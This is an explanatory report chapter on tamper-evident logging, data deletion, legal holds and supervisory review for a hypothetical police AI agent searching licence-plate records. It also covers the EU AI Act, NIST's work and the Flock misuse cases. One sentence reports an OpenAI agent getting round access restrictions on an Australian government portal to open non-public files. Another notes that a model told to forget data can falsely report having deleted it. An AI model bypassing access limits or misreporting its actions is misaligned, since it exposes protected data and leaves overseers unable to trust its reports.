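Even if the database writes the log, an administrator could later edit it. Cryptography can make such an edit detectable, though it can't prevent it. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

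Hashing each entry separately isn't enough, because someone could delete an entry together with its hash. A hash chain prevents this by including the previous hash in each new one:

*hash of entry n = H(previous hash, entry n)*

Suppose the log has eight entries, and entry 3 records R-17's refused request for the plate of the detective's former partner. If an administrator deletes or edits entry 3, the hash of entry 4 changes, and so does every hash after it. An auditor who recalculates the chain will get a different final hash.

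The administrator could recalculate the later hashes too, which would produce a consistent chain without the embarrassing entry. The department therefore has to send the latest hash to someone the administrator doesn't control, such as the state auditor. The auditor can store this hash without seeing the entries, and a SHA-256 hash is only 32 bytes long.

A hash protects an entry only once the department has sent it to the auditor. If the department sends a hash every hour, an administrator could remove the 10:20 request before 11:00 without contradicting the hash the auditor received at 10:00. Sending a hash after every entry would remove most of this delay and, for 40 searches, would add almost no work.

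### Merkle trees

A hash chain is slow to check. To prove that entry 3 belongs to a log of a million entries, the department has to supply enough data to recalculate the chain from that entry to the end. A Merkle tree shortens the proof by combining hashes in pairs.

With eight entries, the system first hashes each one. It combines the eight hashes into four, the four into two and the two into a single hash called the root. If any entry changes, so does the root. An auditor who holds the root and wants to check entry 3 needs only three more hashes from the department, in what is called an inclusion proof:

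| Step | What the auditor hashes | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry 3 | Entry 3 |
| 2 | The result of step 1 with the supplied hash of entry 4 | Entries 3 and 4 |
| 3 | The supplied hash for entries 1 and 2 with the result of step 2 | Entries 1 to 4 |
| 4 | The result of step 3 with the supplied hash for entries 5 to 8 | All eight entries: the root |

If the last result matches the root that the auditor already holds, entry 3 was in the log when the department sent that root. Each doubling of the log adds just one hash to the proof:

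*hashes in the proof = log₂(number of entries), rounded up*

For 1,048,576 entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The auditor doesn't have to see the other entries, so a defence lawyer could check the search that led to a client's arrest without learning whom else the police had looked up.

The auditor must also be able to check that a newer log still contains the old one. If the log grows from 8 entries to 16, the department supplies the combined hash for entries 9 to 16. Hashing the old root with this should give the new root. If it doesn't, someone has changed or reordered the first eight entries. This is called a consistency proof. Other log sizes can need a few more hashes.

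Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach of Rice University applied hash trees to logs in 2009. They assumed that the log's operator might cheat and that outside auditors would keep asking for proofs. For a log of 80 million events, they calculated that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one event was present, while their prototype needed three kilobytes.

The best-known use of the idea is Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers developed after intruders at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued a false certificate for Google's websites in 2011. Browsers use certificates to check that a site is genuine. Public logs now record new certificates in Merkle trees, so website owners can find any that someone else has obtained for their sites.

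A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of a log and give each auditor proofs from a different one. Every proof would succeed, so the auditors would discover the fraud only by comparing roots. If R-17's department sends its roots to both the state auditor and a court, the two should occasionally check that they hold the same roots.

### False entries and missing ones

A hash shows that an entry hasn't changed since the system recorded it, but not that the entry is true. The hash will still match if the detective invented the grey car, or if the entry has the wrong time because the database's clock was slow.

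A hash also can't show that the system logged every event. If an administrator searches the plate records directly and the database writes no entry, there is nothing to hash, so the chain stays intact and every proof succeeds. Numbering the entries doesn't reveal the missing search, because it never received a number.

Certificate Transparency partly solves this problem. Browsers such as Chrome reject a new certificate unless it comes with signed promises from public log operators to include it, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to an attacker. A plate database could similarly withhold the results of each search until a separate log service confirmed that it had stored the entry. R-17 could then get plate records through the normal route only if the search was logged. An administrator who could copy the database's files could still bypass the log, so the department would also need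 to log access to those files.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help monitor how it performs in use. The article sets no general list of fields to record.

It does set a minimum for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in camera footage. The log must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. R-17's entry contains much more, including the grant, the policy version and the reason for the search.

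Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) requires the same of organizations that use these systems. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can change that period for users. By comparison, the FBI's minimum is one year, and Virginia's period for plate searches is two years.

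A case in Infosecurity Magazine's article shows why it matters how long logs are kept. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. Services Australia, the agency concerned, was not told until 10 September, 84 days later. A log kept for six months would still have existed, but nearly half of that time would have passed before the agency's investigators could ask for it.

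Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Surapani and colleagues explain that a system for an Annex III use can avoid the high-risk classification if it performs only a narrow procedural task or preparatory work, but not if it profiles people.

A European police force with an agent like R-17 might therefore not be covered. The Commission's guidance, in AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, excludes plate readers that look for particular vehicles, because they focus on vehicles rather than people, but includes systems that help identify suspects from witness descriptions and other personal data. R-17 would probably fall outside the Act's high-risk rules if it only looked up plates beginning 7KD4, but would probably fall inside them if the detective asked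 it to use travel patterns in the same database to work out which drivers might be burglars.

According to the guidance, plate data could later be used to reconstruct people's travel patterns. The guidance may change, since the Commission published its guidelines on classification as a draft on 19 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. Regardless of the final version, the Law Enforcement Directive already requires European police to log their consultation of personal data.

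The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are as follows.

| High-risk system | When the logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for uses listed in Annex III, including law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
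| New systems covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after it |
| Systems already in use and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without such a change |

These dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are finished, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A police force that introduces a high-risk agent in November 2027 could have until August 2030 to meet the duties, while one that does so a month later would have to meet them immediately. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* states that the delay did not change the Act's core requirements.

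Companies may also disagree about what Article 12 requires. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough where people and AI share the work. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or whether anyone exercised oversight. In R-17's case, a full list of searches wouldn't show whether the detective had read the results before stopping a driver. The argument is persuasive as advice, but Article 12's text is general enough that a company could reasonably claim to comply while logging less.

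### What NIST asked

The United States has no comparable federal rule on agent logs, but NIST has started to examine the problem. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how to ensure that agents log their actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". They also asked how to tie an agent's actions to human authorization so that nobody can later deny them.

Hash chains and Merkle trees address part of the first question, because they can make changes to a record of actions detectable, though they can't prevent the record from being destroyed. Intent is harder, because a tamper-evident log preserves only what the model wrote about its intentions, which may not match them. The wording also suggests that agents would write their own logs, which would be a mistake for a system like R-17's.

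The paper proposes work on logging that would link each action to the agent's identity and make the resulting data and outcomes visible. Separate work would track where prompts and other inputs came from. The project would start with agents inside organizations and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. NIST plans to build examples with commercial products and publish a practical guide.

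The paper asks for advice and sets no requirement, so Surapani and colleagues overstate it when they describe it as calling for logs that agents can't tamper with. The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April 2026, but the project is still officially at the comment stage. A department that wants to use agents now will have to choose its own log format, and may have to change it when the guide appears.

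## Deleting data and keeping the record

A log that a department can't secretly alter is also hard to remove data from, even when the law requires deletion. R-17's entry for 10:15 contains the plate 7KD4193 and the record numbers of three sightings. Under Virginia's time limits, an entry that repeated the time and place of each sighting would keep those details for two years, although the law requires their deletion after 21 days.

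Record numbers avoid most of this problem, because once the database deletes a sighting, its number no longer retrieves anything. But a plate number in the log still shows that police were interested in the driver. The host's log is a bigger problem because it records what R-17 read before each request, including the full sightings. The department should treat those passages as plate data with a 21-day limit, and keep only the times, decisions and request numbers as a log.

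Deleting too much also causes harm. *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, an article from the compliance software company Sprinto on Help Net Security, describes a hypothetical agent that helped decide loan applications for 18 months. Two years after a newer model replaces it, a rejected customer's lawyer asks for the reasons. The lender still has the decision, but routine cleanup has overwritten the prompts and removed the logs. A copy of the agent's final settings doesn't help, because the settings may have changed after it rejected her.

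### Where R-17's results end up

If the oldest of the three sightings is 20 days old when R-17 finds it, the database deletes the original the next day. Every copy needs to carry the original capture date, or other software may start a new 21-day period when R-17 makes the copy. A summary of several sightings should carry the capture date of the oldest.

| Place | What can survive there | What the purge has to do |
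|---|---|---|
| R-17's context, the text the model works from | The sightings as the database returned them | End the session and delete any saved transcript |
| R-17's memory | Notes for later sessions, often with a numerical version for searching | Delete both the notes and the numbers |
| Caches | Stored answers to recent searches | Clear them, or make them expire before the data does |
| Summaries | The same facts in new words | Use a record of each summary's sources to find it, then delete or rewrite it |
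| Reports | Copies in the case file, emails and downloads | Delete the department's copies and notify recipients, unless the report is evidence |
| Sub-agents | R-18's photographs, notes and caches | Delete them from R-18's storage and confirm the result |
| The model provider's logs | Requests and replies that contain the sightings | Agree on a deletion date by contract and check that the provider keeps to it |
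| Backups | Older copies of any of these files | Let them expire or destroy their encryption key; repeat the purge after restoring one |

Summaries are the hardest to find. R-17 might write that "the car is outside the station most weekday mornings", which contains neither a plate nor a record number, so a search of the files for 7KD4193 would miss it.

The host should delete the data, because a model told to forget something can reply that it has done so while the file remains on disk. The same applies to R-18, which may no longer be running when the deletion is due. Sprinto's article recommends recording when an agent's identity was disabled and when it was last used. If the last use came later, something is still using the agent's access and may be making new copies.

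A purge also misses any system that isn't on the department's list. Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on 'unlawful' Europol processing of personal data* describes how three news organizations found that the EU police agency Europol had for years stored sensitive data on systems outside its normal controls. Separately, Dutch police withdrew a message about the activist Frank van der Linde's trip to Berlin for medical treatment, but forgot to withdraw the copy they had sent to Europol.

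### Copies at the model provider

Most organizations use language models run by another company, so the text an agent works from passes through that company's computers. The software running the agent usually resends earlier results with each new request, because the model doesn't retain them. Data that an agent read only once can therefore appear in dozens of the provider's log entries.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires 30 days' data retention from business customers who use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic says sophisticated attacks can span several requests, each of which may look harmless. OpenAI's usual retention limit for business customers who build on its models is also 30 days, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). OpenAI doesn't log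 the text for customers who use its zero data retention service.

The provider's 30-day retention period is too long for a department with a 21-day limit. The provider would keep even a sighting from the day of the search nine days past the limit. It would keep the 20-day-old sighting until it was 50 days old, 29 days past the limit. The host could replace 7KD4193 with "vehicle A" before sending anything to the model, but a list of places and times may still identify the driver.

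In August 2026, OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across several conversations and sends the company a narrow safety signal without the prompts or replies. The customer's data stays on the customer's infrastructure or with OpenAI, encrypted with keys the customer controls. A department that held the only key could make OpenAI's stored copy unreadable by destroying it.

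### Tracing everything that came from a search

Deleting copies on a schedule is easier than undoing the effects of an improper search. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) sets out seven requirements for systems in which agents pass data and tasks to each other. One is that an organization that discovers an improper access must be able to identify every result derived from it, across all later agents and steps, and flag those that people have already received.

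Tallam, who works at Kamiwaza AI, describes a job as a graph. Each point is an action, such as retrieving data or combining results, and each arrow shows data moving from one action to the next. To find what an improper search affected, the department starts at that search and follows every arrow forward.

Suppose R-17 misreads a digit in its twelfth search and retrieves the movements of a stranger's car. The trace might run like this:

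1. R-17 saves the stranger's sightings in its working file.
2. R-18 compares photographs of the two cars and returns a note.
3. R-17 writes a summary from searches 6 and 12 and R-18's note.
4. The detective receives the summary at 12:40 and copies a paragraph into the case file.

All four steps need attention. Deleting the whole summary would also lose the proper results of search 6, so the host should have R-17 rewrite it in a new session without the stranger's data. The detective has to correct the case file. A trace that ended when R-17 delivered the summary would not show that the paragraph was in that file.

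The arrows are less certain than they look, because a language model draws on everything in its context and nobody can reliably say which record influenced which sentence. The safe assumption is that everything R-17 wrote after search 12 in the same session is affected. This marks too much as affected, but running a separate session for each plate would reduce the excess.

Tallam cites a system called PCAS that already records how tool calls, results and messages depend on each other. In tests, PCAS raised agents' compliance with policy from 48% to 93%, but these figures don't measure whether anyone could find all the copies of the data afterwards.

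A software fault can cause improper access even without an attacker or a careless user. Tallam's paper describes a business platform whose software was supposed to confine each user to one workspace. When the software failed to connect a session to the workspace, it silently gave the session a wider scope. The engineers fixed this by making such requests fail. The company would have needed a trace to work out which answers given before the fix contained data from outside the user's workspace.

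Tallam also requires the trace of a job to be complete in itself, so that a reviewer can judge it without rerunning the job or consulting current permissions. This seems to conflict with deletion, because a trace that included all the data would be one more copy to purge. The trace can instead contain identifiers, permissions, decisions and arrows, which are enough to check who had authority and where the results went. But once a photograph is deleted, a reviewer can't use them to check whether R-17 read it correctly.

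### Recording a deletion without its content

A missing file is poor evidence that a department followed its retention rules, because a fault or a guilty officer could have removed it. The purge therefore has to leave a deletion record. In the invented example below, day 0 is the day a camera captured the oldest sighting.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deletion record | D-052 |
| Data | One plate sighting and its copies |
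| Origin | Search 6 under grant G-118 |
| Rule | 21 days after capture; retention schedule, version 4 |
| Due and completed | Day 21, 00:00; completed at 00:07 |
| Places cleared | Plate database, R-17's working file and memory, R-18's cache |
| Outstanding | Model provider's log, due for deletion on day 50 |
| Exceptions | None |
| Responsible | Purge software; the records manager as its named owner |

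The record should leave out the plate, the place and the time of the sighting. It needs a line for outstanding copies because a single "deleted" entry would be false until day 50. The department can test the process by putting an invented plate through the system and searching every storage location for it after the deadline.

Removing just the plate from a log entry would still break the hash chain or Merkle tree that protects the log. Logging an unreadable substitute from the start avoids this problem, and a hash of the plate seems like the obvious choice.

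### Why a hash does not hide a plate

Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a SHA-256 hash to the data. With a plate, nobody has to. A plate with seven characters, each a letter or a digit, has 36 possibilities per character:

*36⁷ = 78,364,164,096*

An attacker who has the log can hash all 78 billion plates and see which result matches. One good graphics card can compute more than a billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so this takes less than 80 seconds. Storing all the hashes would take about 2.5 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

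R-17's log makes the attack easier because the justification includes the start of the plate, 7KD4. That leaves three unknown characters, or 36³ = 46,656 possibilities, and a laptop can try them all in a fraction of a second.

Adding a random value, called a salt, to each plate before hashing makes an attacker's precomputed table of hashes useless. But systems normally store the salt next to the hash, so an attacker who copies the log gets both and can try every plate with the salt. A slow hash function would make each guess take longer, but hardly enough to protect a value with 46,656 possibilities.

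### A key that the department later destroys

The solution is to include a secret key in the calculation. HMAC is the standard method:

*stored value = HMAC(key, plate)*

With a random 256-bit key, an attacker who has only the log would have to guess the key as well as the plate. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, too many to try.

While the key exists, an investigator can still check whether a particular plate was searched. If the detective's former partner complains, the investigator uses the key to calculate the value for the partner's plate and looks for it in the log. After the department destroys the key, nobody can do this for any plate. The entry still shows that R-17 ran its sixth search at 10:15 under grant G-118, and that the database allowed the search and returned three sightings.

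Anyone who has the key can try all 78 billion plates as easily as before, so the people who read the log should not have the key. A separate service can keep it, answer one query at a time and log each query.

A keyed hash only lets a reviewer check a guess, so it doesn't work where the reviewer has to read the plates. Virginia State Police's guidelines include the plate or other search term in the audit log. A Virginia department would do better to encrypt the plate, so that a reviewer with the key can read it, and destroy the key after two years. The hash chain should cover the encrypted text, because destroying the key doesn't change that text.

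Encryption also solves much of the backup problem. The database could encrypt each day's sightings with a new key and destroy that key 21 days later. Every backup of those sightings would then become unreadable at once, including tapes in storage. If the host encrypted R-17's copies with the same key, they would become unreadable too. Before destroying a key, the system has to re-encrypt any sightings the department needs to keep with a different key.

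This only works if the department destroys every copy of the key, including any in the backups of the key service itself. Nobody can prove that no copy remains. Destroying the key also doesn't affect unencrypted text. If R-17 mentions 7KD4193 in the note it adds to a search, or the detective types it into the justification, the plate number will stay readable unless those fields are encrypted too.

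A September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and an EU banking authority, affects how European organizations may share such logs. Finlay's *Signposts from Luxembourg* includes the case among the year's most important on data protection. Under the ruling, data with the names replaced by codes can be personal data for an organization that can reverse the codes, yet anonymous for a recipient that realistically cannot. If a police force sends its log to an outside auditor without the key, a keyed hash of a license plate might therefore be anonymous for the auditor. A plain hash almost certainly would not be, since the auditor could reverse it in a minute or two.

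### When a purge has to stop

Some data has to be kept past its normal limit, as Minnesota's exception for active criminal investigations allows. If one of R-17's sightings shows the suspect's car near the scene, the detective should move that sighting to the case file before day 21, with a reason and a name. Sightings that don't fit the detective's theory may matter as much, because a sighting of the car in another town at the time of the burglary could clear the suspect.

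A request from the person concerned should also stop the purge. In van der Linde's case, the EDPS revealed that Europol had tried to delete his data to avoid showing it to him, according to Computer Weekly. A deletion that looks routine can be an attempt to hide something, so the system should check for open requests and complaints before deleting anything.

A copy may also come under a different law from the original. In the Darashev case, Bulgarian police held an officer for 24 hours on suspicion of robbery and released him after victims failed to identify him. The arrest stayed in his personnel file, and he was repeatedly refused promotion because of it. Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 155* reports that on 4 June 2026 the Court of Justice applied the Law Enforcement Directive to the original investigation but the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's general privacy law,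 to the personnel file. A legal duty can justify keeping the data despite the right to erasure, but only if the duty is clear, precise and foreseeable. The Bulgarian court has to decide whether the duty in this case meets those conditions.

A legal hold is an instruction to preserve data. A hold on R-17's log should identify the records it covers, the authority behind it and a review date, so that it doesn't become permanent through neglect. The system should move the data to separate storage that R-17 can't search. It also has to postpone destroying any key that protects the data, or the department will keep a file that nobody can read. If the normal deletion deadline has passed when the hold ends, the system should purge the data immediately.

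### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

A court can impose a hold on the model provider, and the provider's customers may have no say in it. The New York Times and other news publishers, who are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted the company to stop deleting records of its models' output. At a court conference in January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all of these records, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected that users had asked for deletion and that many privacy laws provided for it.

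On 13 May 2025, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied from then on, even where a user asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. Wang issued it partly because OpenAI had still not said whether it would set the data aside without an order.

According to OpenAI, the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and business customers who used its API without a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with a zero-retention agreement, whose text OpenAI never stored. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) reports that District Judge Stein upheld the order on 26 June.

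The general duty ended on 26 September 2025 under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), entered on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests that came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to continue preserving data from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had named. In a 22 October update, OpenAI said it still held limited data from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team could access.

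If R-17 had run on OpenAI's ordinary API that summer, the department could have deleted its plate records on time and logged OpenAI's copies as due for deletion in 30 days. OpenAI would have kept those copies anyway. A zero-retention agreement would have prevented this, because a legal hold can't preserve text that the provider never stored. Without one, the department needs a contract that requires the provider to report any hold, so that the department can correct the deletion record.

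A court can later demand different data from what was preserved. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

### The order to delete Europol's data

Legislators can override a deletion order, as happened with Europol. National police forces send Europol large datasets, many of which include data on people with no known link to crime. Europol must determine whether each person is a suspect, a witness, a victim or in another category its rules allow. The EDPS, which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, opened an inquiry in April 2019 and reprimanded Europol in September 2020 for storing large amounts of unsorted data.

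On 3 January 2022, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notified Europol of a binding order. The order gave Europol six months to sort each new dataset and twelve months to sort the data it already held, after which it had to erase whatever it hadn't sorted (EDPS, 2022). Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, said that Europol often didn't know exactly what a dataset contained until after analysis, which could take years.

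EU governments were already negotiating changes to Europol's rules, and the Council presidency proposed a new Article 74a to clarify the status of data Europol held, with reference to the January order (Council of the EU, 2022). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/991* (2022) took effect on 28 June, before the twelve months had run out. Articles 74a and 74b let member states retroactively authorize Europol to process datasets they had already sent. Europol could therefore keep using data that the order would have required it to erase by 4 January 2023. The new articles could not restore data that Europol had already erased.

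EDPS (2022) argued that people whose data reached Europol under the old rules had been entitled to expect a check within six months, and that legislators had changed those rules after the supervisor enforced them. The supervisor asked the EU's courts to annul both articles. In September 2023, the General Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the articles were lawful. Wahl (2023) explains in *General Court* that the supervisor, like any ordinary claimant, had to show that the law directly affected it. The judges thought it did not, because the supervisor kept its powers and an administrative order can't restrict what legislators enact.

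Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona, an adviser to the Court of Justice, sided with the supervisor in May 2025, according to Riehle in *AG*. But on 17 November 2026, the court held that the supervisor had no standing to challenge the articles, as Europa Press' *El supervisor europeo de protección de datos pierde recurso contra las reglas* reports. The judgment is final and leaves open whether legislators may retroactively legalize data that a regulator has ordered an agency to delete.

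The European Commission proposed replacing Europol's rules altogether on 24 June 2026. In The Brussels Times' *EU data watchdog warns of risks to privacy in Europol reform overhaul*, the supervisor warns that the draft would let Europol keep data on large numbers of people with no established connection to crime for an "extensive and unspecified" period. Purge software can't calculate a deletion date from an unspecified period.

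## Review by a supervisor

Virginia's 21-day deletion rule also limits how long a supervisor has to compare R-17's searches with the sightings they returned. Police departments have often started such reviews months later, after a complaint or a reporter's question.

### Four times to review

A supervisor can review an agent's access before granting it, while the agent is using it, or after the work is done. The supervisor can also decide at regular intervals whether the agent should remain eligible for access. Only approval beforehand can prevent the first improper search. Review during use can stop the next one, but it is rare. According to Help Net Security, fewer than one in five organizations in Delinea's survey detected their latest case of an agent exceeding its intended access while it was happening. Review afterwards cannot stop any of the searches, but the reviewer can see them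 all together and compare them with the case file.

When a project keeps intelligence after a review, federal rules already require it to record the reviewer's name, the date and an explanation. A review of an agent's access should also record the decision and the material the reviewer looked at. A sergeant may write "approved" after opening the witness statement or after only skimming the request, and an investigator needs to know which. The invented records below show all four kinds of review for R-17.

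| | Before access | During use | After use | Periodic re-approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Sergeant | Sergeant | Lieutenant | Records manager |
| Date | Day of the grant, 08:52 | Same day, 10:24 | Two days later | Every three months |
| Material seen | Justification J-118; witness statement 3 not opened | Refused request for the former partner's plate | All searches, both versions of J-118, the case file | R-17's grants, extensions and refusals since the last review |
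| Decision | Four hours, 40 searches | R-17 may continue; detective to explain the request | Searches accepted; refused request sent to internal affairs | Renewed for burglaries, removed for car thefts |
| Explanation | Recent burglary with a partial plate | The database returned no data | Nothing in the case file mentions the former partner | R-17 had no car theft grants in the period |

Police in Gwinnett County, Georgia, adopted an unusually strict form of prior approval in September 2026, after charging three officers in cases of misuse. Officers must send each search request, with a justification, to their direct supervisor, who decides whether the search is needed and runs it, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Inside the Gwinnett County police audit that exposed license plate data abuse*. This procedure would not suit R-17, which could send a sergeant 40 requests in a minute, so the sergeant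 has to approve the grant as a whole rather than each search.

### How plate-reader misuse came to light

In August 2026, the Washington Post reported that authorities had accused or charged at least 50 officers over unauthorized use of plate readers. The Associated Press report *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) gives the Post's figure as nearly 50. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the cases, according to the Post's article as published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). In 26 cases, investigators said officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners or women they wanted to meet.

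Flock logs every search, but in many departments nobody seems to have read the entries. The police chief of Braselton, Georgia, looked up the plates of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. The woman first learned of it when he texted her that he had used Flock. She learned the extent of the searches from Have I Been Flocked?, a website that collects published search logs. State agents arrested the chief in November 2025, and he died before trial.

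Victims in Milwaukee also used the website to discover that an officer had allegedly searched for them nearly 180 times in two months, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. In Katy, Texas, a woman complained in October 2025 that her former husband, a police officer, was tracking her. The department audited his searches only after her complaint and has no record of any earlier audit, according to Covering Katy News' *Katy Police Department strengthens Flock oversight but has no records of audits*. The former husband has pleaded not guilty.

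Reporters and colleagues exposed other cases. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists 279 incidents, although these include camera errors and wrongful stops as well as officer misuse. In Pinellas County, Florida, journalists noticed odd patterns in the sheriff's logs, which led to the arrest of a deputy accused of searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. In Akron, Ohio, an officer could still search the network while on leave and again while suspended. Akron could have prevented those searches without any review by disabling his account when it sent him home.

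All of these lists include only cases that somebody noticed. By early September, FOX 5 Atlanta had counted just under 50 disclosed incidents in Georgia alone. The Post counted officers rather than incidents, but a single state could hardly have approached its national total within weeks unless that total had missed a lot.

The police department in Savannah, Georgia, learned of misuse from its own logs after it switched on Audit Assistance, an optional Flock feature that looks for unusual searches. In August 2026 it dismissed six employees, four of them officers. State investigators later arrested four of the six and accused them of searching for personal reasons.

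Another of the six had lent her login to her husband, an agent with the federal immigration agency ICE. Auditors found 983 searches for 97 plates under her name, according to IBTimes UK's *Savannah Police Officer Fired for Giving Flock Login to ICE Agent Husband*. She told investigators that he had run most of them, and he said that every name was an ICE target. Savannah shared its data with more than 1,700 agencies, but ICE was not one of them. The log was wrong about who had searched, and investigators learned the truth only by interviewing the couple. An AI agent that signs in as the person who launched it would create the same problem, and it may not be able to explain what it did.

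### Flock's changes of August 2026

Flock announced new rules on 13 August, about a week after the Post's article. Flock's chief executive describes them in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026).

| Subject | Before | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal searches | Agencies could choose to use Audit Assistance | All police customers must use it by the end of 2026 |
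| Lock-out | An administrator had to suspend a user | The system suspends users whose activity meets set criteria, until an administrator reviews it |
| Case code | Optional since July 2025 | Required for every police search by the end of 2026 |
| Emergencies | No general requirement to override | Agencies can bypass the case code, but the system flags each such search for review |
| Retention | 30 days by default | 7 days by default; "Evidence Mode" keeps specific data longer for an active investigation |
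| Searches by outside agencies | An agency chose whom to share with | An agency can also choose the offences for which others may search its cameras |

By 24 September, Flock had replaced the free-text reason with a menu of offence categories based on the FBI's crime-reporting system, according to TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason* (2026). The case-number rule was due by the end of the year, and the company was still working on the lock-out. But police in Katy say they switched on automatic lock-outs in June, so some form of the feature may already have existed.

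Departments were moving at different speeds. Officers in Fall River, Massachusetts, entered case numbers in more than half of their August searches, according to La Nación's *Fall River police entered vague, nonsensical reasons for Flock searches*. 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026) reported in November that Atlanta's police had set up a monthly audit, revised their policy and retrained staff.

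The retention change is smaller than it appears from the headline figure. New customers start with a seven-day retention period, but existing customers keep their current period unless they opt in. An agency can keep data for up to a year with approval from an elected official or body.

If a department deletes sightings after seven days but audits its searches once a month, the auditor can't see what most of the searches returned. The department would have to audit its searches weekly, or save the results of those its software flags.

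### The company's case and the objections

Flock argues that people cause misuse and that its logs expose them. Langley told the Post that misuse was inevitable, and that the company could make sure officers knew they would be held accountable. In July, Flock (2026) said that Audit Assistance had led to investigations, dismissals and arrests in cases that agencies might otherwise have missed. The company also points out that offenders are a small share of its 140,000 active users. Fifty offenders would be one in 2,800 users, but the fifty include only officers who were caught, and Flock told the Senate that it keeps no single count of confirmed misuse.

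The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, mostly criticized the changes. It welcomed shorter retention as a possible "step in the right direction", but warned that Evidence Mode could preserve large amounts of data on innocent drivers if any search triggered it. Langley describes a narrower use, in which detectives preserve specific data for an active investigation. Whether the ACLU's concern applies depends on what the software actually saves.

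The ACLU also doubts controls that rely on an officer's stated reason. In 2025, Flock introduced a filter to block forbidden searches, such as those related to abortion in some states, but officers found that it accepted "investigation" and even "hehehe" as reasons. A menu prevents nonsense entries, but an officer can still choose a false category, and the offence filter for outside agencies depends on that choice. Case numbers are harder to fake if the software checks them against the department's records, although an officer can still enter a real one to search for an unrelated plate.

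The ACLU objects that nobody independent has tested Audit Assistance. It says we can't tell whether the tool catches 95% or 5% of the officers who misuse the system, because we don't know how many do. Flock won't publish the criteria because it says offenders would learn to avoid them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). That is a reasonable ground for keeping them from the public, but not from an outside evaluator. Flock also said at the launch in April that the tool looks for searches "outside an agency's typical usage", so it may work worst in a department where misuse is common.

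Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing two cities over plate readers, argues that review by police can't work. It cites its case against Norfolk, Virginia, where it says the auditors were understaffed. One Norfolk officer repeatedly gave "la la la la" as the reason for a search without anyone noticing. The firm wants police to get a warrant before they search. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia, told the Post that this could delay the response to urgent threats. The main advantage of a warrant over Flock's proposals is that someone outside the department must approve the search beforehand.

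### Reading 1,000 searches a day

The volume of searches partly explains the complaint about understaffing. If a department's agents run 1,000 plate searches a day and a supervisor needs two minutes to compare each one with its case, reviewing them all would take about 33 hours of work a day, which would occupy about four people full-time.

A random sample is much cheaper. Reading 2% of the searches takes 40 minutes. If *k* of the day's searches are improper and the supervisor reads a fraction *f* of them all, the chance of reading at least one improper search is:

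*1 − (1 − f)^k*

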